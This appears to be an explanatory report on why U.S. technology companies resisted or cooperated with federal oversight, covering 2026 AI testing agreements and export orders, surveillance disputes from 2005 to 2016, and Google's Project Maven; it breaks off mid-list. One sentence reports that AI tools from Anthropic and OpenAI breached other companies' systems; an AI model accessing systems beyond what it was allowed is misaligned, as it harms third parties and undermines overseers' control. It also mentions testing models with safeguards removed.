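# U.S. technology companies and federal oversight of AI: why they held back and what changed

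## What federal oversight of AI involves and what a company risks by cooperating

Several U.S. federal agencies oversee artificial intelligence (AI) by buying, testing, restricting and investigating the systems private companies build. The country has no single AI regulator, and as of December 2026 no general federal law requires a company to submit a new model for testing before release. The federal government has relied largely on voluntary evaluations, partnerships with industry and powers that agencies already held, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress.

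Large technology companies resisted parts of the government for much of the past two decades over user data, military contracts and regulation. But since 2023, the leading AI developers have agreed to let federal staff examine their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had all signed such agreements by May 2026.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. A thief who copies the weights therefore has the product without paying to train it. A developer can keep the weights and still give outsiders access by running the model on its own computers and letting them send it questions and tasks.

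The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement and standards agency inside the Commerce Department. It has no power to punish AI companies and generally works by asking for cooperation. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)* lists among the agency's legal authorities one to "request" that manufacturers take part in voluntary product standards. NIST houses the federal office that tests AI models, called the testing center here for short. That office began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026.

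In pre-deployment testing, outsiders evaluate a model before its public release. Safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, can hinder this testing, because a tester who receives only refusals learns little about what the model can do. Developers therefore frequently give the testing center versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement of the May 2026 agreements. As a result, officials may work with a more dangerous version of a model than customers receive.

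### Four roles of the government

The federal government deals with AI companies as a customer, an investigator seeking user data, a regulator or prosecutor, and a technical tester. How freely a company can refuse depends on which role the government is playing.

The government buys access to AI models for the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025), the intelligence agencies and civilian departments. A company can ordinarily decline to sell, or hold out for limits on how officials use its product, but officials can penalize it for refusing. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that in February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic until the end of the week to accept its terms for military use. Officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain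 risk, a finding that restricts the use of a supplier's products in defense work. They also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize orders for national defense.

How far that law applies to AI is unsettled. Analysts at Lawfare, a legal publication, thought the Biden administration's earlier use of the Act made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the law does not cover AI at all, but that this would not make every demand lawful. An order to serve the Pentagon ahead of other buyers may raise different questions from an order to supply a model without its usual limits.

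The government acts as an investigator mainly through the Federal Bureau of Investigation, federal prosecutors and, for foreign intelligence, the National Security Agency (NSA). They seek records about a company's users, which for an AI developer can include what people have typed to a chatbot. They use subpoenas, court orders, search warrants and directives under surveillance law, some of which forbid the company from telling the user. A company cannot lawfully ignore a valid demand, but it can ask a court to narrow or cancel one, and it can design its products so that it holds less data.

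Regulators and prosecutors do not need a company's consent either, although the company can fight them in court. The Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive business practices and shares competition cases with the Justice Department. The Commerce Department controls exports, but this power mattered little to AI developers' own models until June 12, 2026, when Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

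The government did not publish its order to Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Officials had sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security considers the order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere, including people living in the United States.

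The Justice Department's role grew in the same month. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Donald Trump told the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The obvious targets are criminals who use the models, but the order doesn't exempt the firms that make them. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, that by early August Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their own AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The main computer-crime statute generally requires intent or knowledge, so a prosecution over an accident looks unlikely.

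The testing center does most of the technical testing. It leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The June order gave the NSA a classified counterpart to this role. The NSA's director decides how strong a model's hacking abilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model", and developers can then offer the government early access to it.

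A company can refuse all of this. The center works through voluntary agreements, which a company may leave without legal penalty, and under the order, the testing provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. A company also doesn't have to act on what the testers find. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that nobody at the AI firms or in the federal government is legally required to listen to the center.

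The Associated Press contrasted federal oversight of AI with car safety, where federal officials crash cars into walls, publish the data and set binding national standards (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

A company may resist the government in one role and cooperate with it in another. Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 while it had an agreement giving NIST access to its major new models before and after release. A company may also contest a warrant for a user's records and still sell software to the agency that sought it. One therefore can't infer much about a company's attitude to testing from evidence that it "fought the government" without knowing which part of the government it fought and over what.

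The Commerce Department houses both the voluntary testing center and the export control officials whom companies must deal with. Much of the risk in cooperating is that what a company shows one office may reach another.

### What a company risks

Trade secrets are the most direct concern. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies that take part in the June 2026 framework may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). It also noted that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. The order provides for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual-property requirements, and existing law protects some of what companies give to agencies. These protections deter careless or disloyal officials more reliably than they stop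 a foreign intelligence service. A company has the most to lose if its model's weights leak. The May 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, and if officials ran a model on their own classified machines, the weights would have to be on those machines.

A company may also fear that officials will use the findings against it. Evaluators from across the government may take part in the center's tests, so the results do not necessarily stay with the technical staff. Rozen reported that when the White House finalized its voluntary hacking tests in August 2026, an official did not immediately explain how the government would report results or what metrics it would use. A developer deciding whether to join could not have known the consequences of a bad score.

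The June export order only partly supports the fear. The testing center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline. But according to Transformer, those evaluations had little influence on the order, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet officials and business leaders. On this account, cooperation did not cause the order but also did not protect the company, which may trouble a developer just as much.

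Cooperating can delay a model's release. The framework gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for that period. The delay may be shorter than 30 days, since that is the maximum and the access can overlap with a company's own final checks. Even so, a few weeks can matter when rivals release new models in quick succession.

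Foreign customers may lose trust in a supplier with close ties to the U.S. government. After a government order, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cyber and technology sectors, and an expert quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) expected the move to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region. Frustration does not necessarily mean lost business. The suspension also resulted from a compulsory order rather than a test, but a foreign bank or hospital may not draw that distinction after seeing that a U.S. official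 can cut off a tool it relies on.

Employees have mostly been angry about their companies selling to the government. In 2018, for example, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is different from selling to the government, but employees may be less willing to make that distinction when military and intelligence agencies help run the tests.

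### What it may gain

Federal contracts are the most obvious attraction of cooperating, because the government is a large buyer. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff. The June order does not make such contracts depend on testing, but a company may still expect officials to prefer a supplier whose models they already know.

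Testing can also give a company knowledge it could not obtain alone. Government specialists know things about weapons and hostile hackers that they cannot publish, and the order provides for sharing the classified assessments with developers where appropriate. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much companies have learned. Transformer observed that the documents accompanying OpenAI's and Anthropic's mid-2026 models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British government's AI Security Institute and none found by the American center. The American center may have found fewer, or its findings may have stayed secret.

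A company that cooperates may also gain credibility with customers and the public, since an independent examination is more convincing than the company's own assurance. This benefit shrank in June 2026, when the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. A developer can still announce that federal experts have tested its model, but customers cannot read what the experts concluded.

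Companies also gain an ally abroad. One of the center's tasks, according to its NIST page, is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". At home, cooperation may lead to milder laws or none, and economists have studied this motive in some detail.

### Self-regulation as a way to forestall law

The economists' work began with pollution. When American firms took up voluntary environmental programs, the change looked "strange, if not downright suspicious", as the economist Thomas Lyon put it in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) offered one explanation, treating politics as a market that consumers can enter. People who want a law must organize, raise money and lobby, and they will do so only if the law would benefit them enough to justify the expense and effort. If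 firms clean up part of the way on their own, a law would add less, and organizing may no longer be worthwhile. Firms can therefore avoid a strict rule by adopting weaker limits that they choose themselves.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals. They measured the threat of regulation by growth in conservation group membership, and found that a greater threat led firms to cut their releases. The measure is indirect, since rising membership might also reflect customers who prefer cleaner firms. Maxwell and colleagues also set out conditions under which forestalling a law through self-regulation leaves some people better off and nobody worse off, once one counts the costs of influencing policy.

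Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proposed law would cost a firm 100 and has a 40% chance of passing. The expected cost of doing nothing is 40. Joining a voluntary scheme would cost 20 and cut the chance of the law to 10%, leaving an expected legal cost of 10. The total is 30, so the firm joins. If joining also exposes the firm to 15 in expected harm from disclosure, through leaks or unwelcome use of the findings, the total rises to 45 and the firm refuses.

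In general, let L be the cost of the law, p its chance of passing without the scheme and q its chance with it. Let c be the cost of the scheme and d the expected harm from disclosure. The firm joins when

c + qL + d < pL, or equivalently d < (p − q)L − c.

With the numbers above, the right-hand side of the second inequality is 10, so the firm will join if the expected harm from disclosure is below 10. If that harm were 15, the firm would join only if it also gained a contract or other benefit worth more than 5. The threat of law matters even more. If the law had only a 15% chance of passing, the scheme could save the firm at most 15, less than the 20 it costs, and the firm would stay out even with no risk of disclosure.

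The example leaves out other firms. If one company's membership lowered the chance of a law by only six percentage points, the company would spend 20 to save an average of 6, and each company would prefer that its rivals join instead. Joint announcements by a whole industry avoid this problem because each firm can make its promise conditional on the others'.

A voluntary agreement does not prove that the government seriously threatened to legislate. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, examined programs in which the government offers firms modest technical help and good publicity. Federal AI testing fits that description fairly well. Lyon argued that such programs may be weak tools that officials use when political opposition has made stronger ones impossible. If so, a company signs because the program requires little of it and brings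 some benefits, and its signature is better evidence of the government's weak position than of the company's fear of regulation.

Firms may have other motives. Innes and Sam (2008), writing on pollution programs, listed fewer inspections and enforcement actions, protection from future liability, and the hope of tighter standards that raise rivals' costs. The testing center has no inspections to waive, so leniency would have to come from other agencies. The motive of burdening rivals applies more readily to AI, because a month of federal testing is a smaller relative burden for a large developer with its own security staff than for a small competitor.

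## Disputes over user data, 2005 to 2016

Between 2005 and 2016, the largest internet companies clashed with the federal government mostly over information about their users. Google, Yahoo and Apple each fought a government demand in court, and documents leaked in 2013 showed the public how much data intelligence agencies were collecting through American companies. The officials in these disputes acted as investigators or parties to a lawsuit, not as technical testers.

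### Subpoenas, warrants and foreign-intelligence orders

A company's duties depend on the kind of demand it receives. Officials can issue a subpoena for basic account details, usually without a judge's approval. To read a user's emails in a criminal case, they need a search warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause to believe that the place to be searched contains information related to a crime. Subpoenas made up 68% of U.S. government requests to Google in the second half of 2012, and warrants made up 22%, according to *Transparency Report* (Salgado, 2013).

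A special court reviews foreign-intelligence demands in secret under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). Traditionally the government had to show probable cause that a particular target was a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added to the act in 2008, removed that requirement for foreigners outside the United States. The court approves the program's rules and the categories of information sought each year, but the government does not tell the court whom it will target, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency. The table below draws on the board's report and on Google's guide to the demands it receives.

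| Demand | Who approves it | What the government must show | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually no judge | Relevance to an investigation or lawsuit | Basic subscriber details and some internet addresses |
| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause linking the information to a crime | Content such as emails, documents and photos |
| National Security Letter | No judge | Relevance to a national security investigation | Limited subscriber information |
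| Traditional FISA order | The FISA court, for each target | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | Live surveillance and stored content |
| Section 702 directive | The FISA court, for the yearly program only | Reasonable belief that the target is a foreigner abroad, and a foreign-intelligence purpose | Messages to or from the target's accounts |

Either side in a civil lawsuit can also subpoena records from an outsider to the case. Google contested such a subpoena in 2006 as irrelevant and too burdensome.

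### Gonzales v. Google

The Justice Department wanted Google's data to defend a law against online pornography. The Child Online Protection Act of 1998 barred commercial websites from making material "harmful to minors" available to children. The American Civil Liberties Union challenged the act, and in 2004 the Supreme Court kept it on hold because the government had not shown that it would work better than filtering software. Government lawyers then commissioned a study of filters. They wanted a sample of web addresses and search queries to test the filters on, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Compel* (2006).

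The federal government sent subpoenas to Google, AOL, Yahoo and Microsoft. The other three companies appeared to be producing data, but Google objected. The government originally demanded every web address in Google's index and every query users entered in June and July 2005. During negotiations, it reduced this to a random sample of one million addresses and one week of queries. By the court hearing in March 2006, it was asking for only 50,000 addresses and 5,000 queries.

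The government had a reasonable case for the smaller request. It wanted only the text of queries, without names or computer addresses, and it offered to pay Google's costs. It also argued that a study of internet search would be incomplete without the most popular search engine, which had about 45% of the market. Google replied that the data would not help the study much, that extracting it would take up to eight days of engineering time, and that even small samples could expose trade secrets. It also said that users would search less if they thought Google was giving in to the government.

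Judge James Ware ordered Google to produce the 50,000 addresses but refused the request for queries. Both samples were meant to help build a list of websites for testing filters, so the queries would have added little. Ware decided that this small benefit did not justify the loss of users' trust. He thought some users' expectation of privacy might be unreasonable, since Google's privacy policy promised to protect only information that identified a person. But he accepted that even an unreasonable expectation could affect how often people used Google.

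Ware also raised a privacy concern that neither side had fully addressed. People search for their own names and even their Social Security numbers, so the text of a query can reveal who typed it. Government lawyers promised to use the data only in the lawsuit, but a Justice Department spokesman had told Newsweek that officials would probably pass on anything that "raised alarms". Ware did not decide whether privacy law protected the queries, because he had already refused the government access to them on other grounds.

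Search Engine Journal's *Google Victorious in DOJ Search Data & URL Ruling* called the decision a big win for Google. But Google had gained much of this before the ruling, through negotiation and because the government scaled back its demand. The government had also weakened its position by telling the court it already had enough data from the other search engines and wanted Google's to add "substantial luster". Ware said his decision did not indicate how he would have ruled on the original demand. Google had shown that a company could object to a broad request and end up disclosing far less, but it had not established a general right to keep search queries from the government.

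### Yahoo's secret challenge

Yahoo did not fight the 2005 subpoena, but two years later it refused a more serious demand. The Protect America Act of 2007, a temporary forerunner of Section 702, let senior officials direct companies to assist in surveillance of people the officials reasonably believed to be abroad. Yahoo argued that the directives it received violated its customers' Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches, in particular because there were no individual warrants.

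The government asked the FISA court in November 2007 to compel Yahoo to comply. On April 25, 2008, the court ruled that the warrant requirement had an exception for foreign intelligence and that the government had adequate safeguards, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2014). Yahoo prepared to appeal and asked to delay compliance in the meantime.

The Justice Department then asked for a fine of at least $250,000 for each day that Yahoo disobeyed, doubling every week. It set out these terms in the *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt*, filed on May 9, 2008 and declassified in 2014. At the minimum rate the first week would have cost $1.75 million, and the total after n weeks would have been

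$1.75 million × (2ⁿ − 1).

The Washington Post calculated that the fine would have reached about $7.2 billion after 12 weeks, roughly Yahoo's revenue for all of 2008. The court never imposed it. On the day of the motion, the court refused Yahoo's request for a delay, and Yahoo began handing over data while it continued its appeal, which it lost in August.

Secrecy made the case harder for Yahoo to fight. Its lawyers had to wait four days to inspect the April ruling, and then could not take notes. They received a copy on May 5, and the government demanded an answer that day, according to the lawyers' account quoted in Techdirt's *More Yahoo vs. The NSA*. The government also filed arguments and evidence that Yahoo never saw. A public company would normally have to tell shareholders about a fine large enough to ruin it, but the order and the case were classified.

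The Justice Department defended the threatened fine in 2014, saying it had sought penalties only after Yahoo lost in court and then refused to obey the ruling. Courts commonly use fines to enforce their orders. The appeals court also agreed that the surveillance was reasonable, citing safeguards such as procedures for choosing targets and limits on keeping information about Americans. But the threatened fine made it very expensive for Yahoo to wait for that decision before complying.

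ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*, citing the Post, reported that officials, with the court's permission, showed papers from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to cooperate. Yahoo's resistance thus made it easier for the government to obtain data from its competitors. Yahoo got no public credit for resisting, because its name remained secret until 2013. Its former in-house counsel Elizabeth Banker, quoted by Yahoo's law firm ZwillGen, said the company had taken a stand without expecting publicity.

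### PRISM and "direct access"

On June 6, 2013, the Guardian and the Washington Post reported on PRISM, an NSA program for collecting messages and files from American internet services. Their source was Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who had leaked classified documents. In an article that Common Dreams republished as *NSA Taps in to Systems of Google, Facebook, Apple and others* (2013), the Guardian said that the agency had "direct access" to the companies' systems. Many readers took this to mean that NSA analysts could search the servers whenever they liked.

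The companies denied giving the NSA direct access to their servers. In *What the ...?*, Page and Drummond (2013) wrote for Google that the government had no direct access or "back door" to the company's data centers and that they had never heard of PRISM. The Guardian then published the NSA slide behind its claim, which described collection "directly from the servers" of the companies, according to *The NSA's Prism & its Capabilities* (Gallagher, 2013).

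The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later explained how PRISM worked. The NSA first chose a foreign target abroad and identified an account the person used, such as an email address. The FBI sent the address to the company, which had already received a Section 702 directive. The company then had to provide messages to and from that address until the government withdrew the request. Officials could not use this process to search for a word like "bomb" or for a person's name.

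The slide therefore probably referred to data that came from the companies themselves. The NSA also collected data "upstream", from the cables and switches that carry internet traffic, with help from the telecommunications companies that ran them. According to The New York Times' *Government's Threat of Daily Fine for Yahoo Shows Aggressive Push for Data*, Yahoo's court papers, released in 2014, provided some of the clearest support for the companies' denials. A company could also have received directives without learning the NSA's internal name for the program.

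But the denials gave users an incomplete picture, because the government was obtaining private messages on a large scale and secrecy rules kept the companies from describing their part in it. Officials estimated that they had targeted 89,138 people under Section 702 in 2013. As of mid-2011, PRISM supplied 91% of the internet communications the NSA acquired under that section each year.

The board found that the Section 702 program had produced valuable intelligence and saw no evidence of intentional abuse. But it worried about how many Americans' messages the agencies acquired when Americans wrote to foreign targets, and about officials searching the collected data for particular Americans. In 2011, a FISA court judge had ruled that the NSA's rules for handling some upstream data violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and the agency changed them.

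### The tapping of data-center links

In October 2013 the Washington Post reported, again from Snowden's documents, that the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ were secretly copying data from the private cables that linked Google's and Yahoo's data centers abroad. The companies constantly moved users' information along these cables to keep backup copies and speed up their services. Google encrypted the traffic between its users and its servers, but it had not yet encrypted all the traffic between its data centers. An NSA slide used a smiley face to mark the point where the encryption ended.

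The tapping differed from PRISM because the companies did not take part. They received no directives to check, count or challenge. The agencies worked outside the United States, where the NSA could act under a presidential order on foreign intelligence without the FISA court's approval. According to the Post, the NSA had sent about 181 million records from this program to its headquarters in one 30-day period.

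The NSA replied that it pursued only valid foreign-intelligence targets and denied collecting data abroad to get around American law. Spying on foreign communications is a large part of the agency's job, but Google and Yahoo kept the messages of Americans and foreigners on the same worldwide networks. David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, said the company was "outraged". Google could hardly reassure customers by saying that its lawyers reviewed every government request if the government could also take data without making a request.

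### Encryption, lawsuits and reform

The companies responded first with engineering. Google sped up work it had already begun to encrypt the links between its data centers, and Yahoo announced in April 2014 that it had encrypted its own. Microsoft promised similar changes, and its general counsel, Brad Smith, compared government snooping to the threat from sophisticated hackers. Encrypting the links made secret copying from cables much harder, which pushed agencies back towards legal demands such as warrants and directives. The companies could still comply with these because they could read most of the data.

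Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn also asked the FISA court for permission to publish how many national security demands they received. They argued that the First Amendment protected their right to give users accurate numbers, which they expected to be less alarming than the rumors. The government answered that precise figures for each company would show terrorists and foreign spies which services to avoid.

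The two sides settled in January 2014, and the companies dropped their lawsuits. A company could now report each type of national security demand in bands of 1,000, such as 0 to 999, or combine all of them and use bands of 250. It had to wait six months to publish figures on FISA orders, and two years to include the first order covering a new service. Readers could now tell roughly how large the surveillance was, but they still couldn't distinguish a company that received no orders from one that received several hundred. Maynard explains in *Google User Data Requests* that Google's figures on these demands still come only in ranges.

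In December 2013, eight companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook, started a joint campaign called Reform Government Surveillance. They asked governments to limit bulk data collection, strengthen court oversight and let companies publish more about the demands they received. Congress adopted some of these proposals in the USA Freedom Act of 2015, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records but left Section 702 in force.

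### Apple and the FBI

Apple's dispute with the FBI in 2016 grew partly out of the move to stronger encryption. Apple had previously extracted data from locked iPhones for investigators who had a warrant. In 2014 it redesigned the phone's software so that the user's passcode protected most of the contents, and Apple could no longer retrieve them.

In December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5c owned by the county government. Investigators had a warrant and the county's consent to search it, but the phone imposed growing delays between passcode guesses and might erase its data after ten wrong ones.

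On February 16, 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to write software that would switch off these protections and let the FBI try passcodes electronically. Apple could restrict the software to this one phone and run it on its own premises. Pym relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers.

Apple had already given the FBI the data it held from Farook's online backups, but it argued that Congress had never authorized forcing it to create a new tool. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten staff two to four weeks, but it was more worried about the precedent. If one judge could order this software for a terrorism case, others could order it for drug cases, and foreign governments could demand the same. The company also argued that computer code is speech, so the government could not force Apple to write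 it.

The government's case had considerable strengths. The killer was dead, the phone's owner had consented, and a judge had approved the search. In 1977 the Supreme Court had upheld an order under the same act requiring a telephone company to help investigators record the numbers a suspect dialed. Government lawyers argued that Apple had created the obstacle itself and that its refusal reflected concern for its brand. Apple's reputation for privacy did help it sell phones, but a commercial motive would not make its legal argument unsound. Later in February a federal judge in Brooklyn rejected a similar request in a drug case.

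The day before a hearing in March, the Justice Department said that an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it reported that the FBI had obtained the data, and it withdrew its request. Apple therefore did not have to write the software, and no higher court issued a ruling that would bind either side in later cases. The department's inspector general found in 2018 that poor communication within the FBI had delayed the search for outside help.

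### How often companies complied

These court fights were exceptions. Google has published counts of government requests since 2010, and Microsoft, Apple, Facebook and Yahoo later did the same, as MPR News' *Governments mining Google for more personal data* (2013) reported. Engadget's *Google's latest transparency report reveals 88 percent of US information requests* (2013) reported that Google produced at least some data for 88% of U.S. requests in the second half of 2012. Marketplace's *How the U.S. requests user data from Google* (2015) reported a share of 78% for the first half of 2015.

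Worldwide, Google disclosed some data in response to 76% of requests in late 2010, 60% in late 2016 and 82% in the first half of 2024, according to Google's *Global requests for user information*. Requests per half-year rose from 14,201 to 236,520 over the same period. These totals leave out demands under U.S. national security laws.

The percentages are an imperfect measure of how much Google cooperates. Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs* explains that a request counts as producing data even if the company objected to most of it and disclosed only a little. A request may have produced nothing because Google objected or because it had no matching data. The figures still show that Google did not generally refuse to work with investigators.

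AI developers now publish similar reports. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content and 146 of 224 requests for other account information. Anthropic provided data for both of the content requests it received and for 7 of 20 other requests.

### The cost of appearing close to Washington

Foreign customers had the most reason to object to PRISM. Section 702 permits the targeting of foreigners abroad without the individual court approval required to target Americans, and a foreign company or government could often choose another supplier. Scheer's *Tech Companies Deny Secret Collaboration With NSA* quotes a press report that the NSA regarded the identities of its corporate partners as PRISM's most sensitive secret and feared that these companies would withdraw if the public found out.

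In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. The forecast relied on assumptions about lost market share, and the companies kept growing abroad. But some customers left. In 2014 the German government announced that it would end a contract with the telecommunications company Verizon, citing concerns about surveillance.

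The companies also faced legal trouble in Europe. In October 2015, in a case brought by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the European Union's highest court struck down an arrangement that thousands of companies had used to send personal data to the United States. A white paper from the Future of Privacy Forum (2015) argued that PRISM was a lawful and reasonable response to new technology. Its author had recently sat on a panel in Belgium on whether European and American law could coexist. Third Way's *Guide to Section 702 Reform* later treated foreign distrust of American technology companies as one of two main problems for Congress to fix.

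Companies learned that customers would judge them by whatever cooperation with the government was visible or suspected. Yahoo had risked enormous fines to fight surveillance in court, but it could not tell customers about the case when its name appeared in the PRISM documents. After 2013, companies had a commercial reason to contest some demands for user data openly and to publish what they could about the rest. That reason was strongest for Google and Facebook, which the Federal Trade Commission had already accused of breaking their privacy promises. Companies still sold to the government, and in 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage.

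Foreign customers still ask whether American officials can reach data stored outside the United States. Microsoft says they occasionally do. In the second half of 2025, the company received 5,587 demands for consumer data from U.S. law enforcement, of which 115 were warrants for content stored abroad.

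## Military contracts and employee protest at Google, 2017 to 2022

Google's next major dispute over government work was with its own employees. In September 2017 it agreed to supply AI to Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing drone footage. Nine months later, after employees protested, it promised not to renew the contract. The Pentagon was a customer this time, so Google could turn down the work without going to court. Google avoided the military's most contentious AI projects for several years but never entirely stopped selling to the Pentagon.

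### What Project Maven did

Military drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set up Project Maven to process the footage with machine learning. In March 2018 *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, a Gizmodo article by Conger and Cameron, revealed Google's role in the project. According to the article, the Pentagon wanted software that could detect and label objects in as many as 38 categories, including cars, buildings and people.

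The software examined each video frame separately and marked whatever it recognized. It might recognize a truck in one frame and miss it in the next, so the marks flickered and distracted the analysts. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, described these early problems to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Special forces in Somalia, where the Maven team first tried the software in the field, soon disconnected it.

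They later found some uses for it. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the analysts had seen. But more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong at that stage, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book. The military had extended Maven to more than 60 sites by the end of 2018.

Google said that the software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses". The software did not fire weapons or order strikes, but analysts were using Maven to support drone strikes against the Islamic State within months of its launch, according to The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018). Flagging an image can be an early step towards a strike even if people make every later decision. Manson found that the Maven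 team had wanted from the start to put AI on the drones themselves, and perhaps on missiles, which the public did not know at the time.

### Google's part and the value of the contract

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven day to day, thought Google was the best possible supplier. He first approached the company's two leading AI research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, without success. Google's cloud computing division, which was looking for customers, took the work. Cukor hoped it would provide the detection algorithms and a digital map showing officers the results. Google publicly described a smaller role, saying it was supplying tools from TensorFlow, its freely available machine-learning software, for use on unclassified data.

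Google did not announce the deal. It worked through the contractor ECS Federal, and neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent. Fei-Fei Li, the cloud division's chief scientist, warned colleagues that the story would be "red meat to the media", according to emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018).

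Reports of the contract's value vary widely. Diane Greene, head of the cloud division, told employees it was worth "only" $9 million. In a September 2017 email, Aileen Black of Google's defense sales team put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. Black also expected spending of $250 million a year as the program grew. The Intercept took this as a forecast of Google's revenue, but Black's wording could also refer to the Pentagon's total budget for Maven.

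Black saw benefits beyond the contract. The Pentagon was speeding up the security certification of Google's cloud services, which she called "priceless", and Maven was directly related to a much larger cloud contract that Google hoped to win.

### The revolt of 2018

Many employees learned of the project from an internal mailing list in late February 2018. In April, thousands of them signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel it. They also wanted an enforceable policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

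The signers argued that Google could not hand moral responsibility for its technology to its customers. They also predicted that Maven would irreparably damage Google's brand and its "ability to compete for talent", according to an extract from the letter published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. They anticipated the reply that Microsoft and Amazon did military work too, and said that Google should follow its own motto, "Don't be evil". SiliconANGLE's *Thousands of Google employees don’t want to help Pentagon wage war* (2018) reported Google's answer that the technology was meant to save lives and spare people tedious work.

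About a dozen employees resigned, in what Gizmodo (2018) called the first known mass resignations at Google over one of its business decisions. Academic researchers published a letter of support, which an early signatory reproduced in *An open letter to tell Google* (2018). By June, more than 4,000 employees had signed the original letter, about 5% of the 80,000 people that Google's parent company, Alphabet, employed at the end of 2017.

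On June 1 Greene told the cloud division that the contract would end in March 2019 with "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). She said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018).

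The employees had asked Google to cancel its Maven contract immediately, but the company worked on the project for another nine months. Its algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended. Another company then maintained the same algorithms until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work. Google also kept a small connection to the project. Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, said in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that the firm taking over would run some of its Maven work on Google's ordinary cloud computing service.

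### The AI principles

Google published a set of AI principles on June 7, 2018, six days after Greene's announcement. It listed seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

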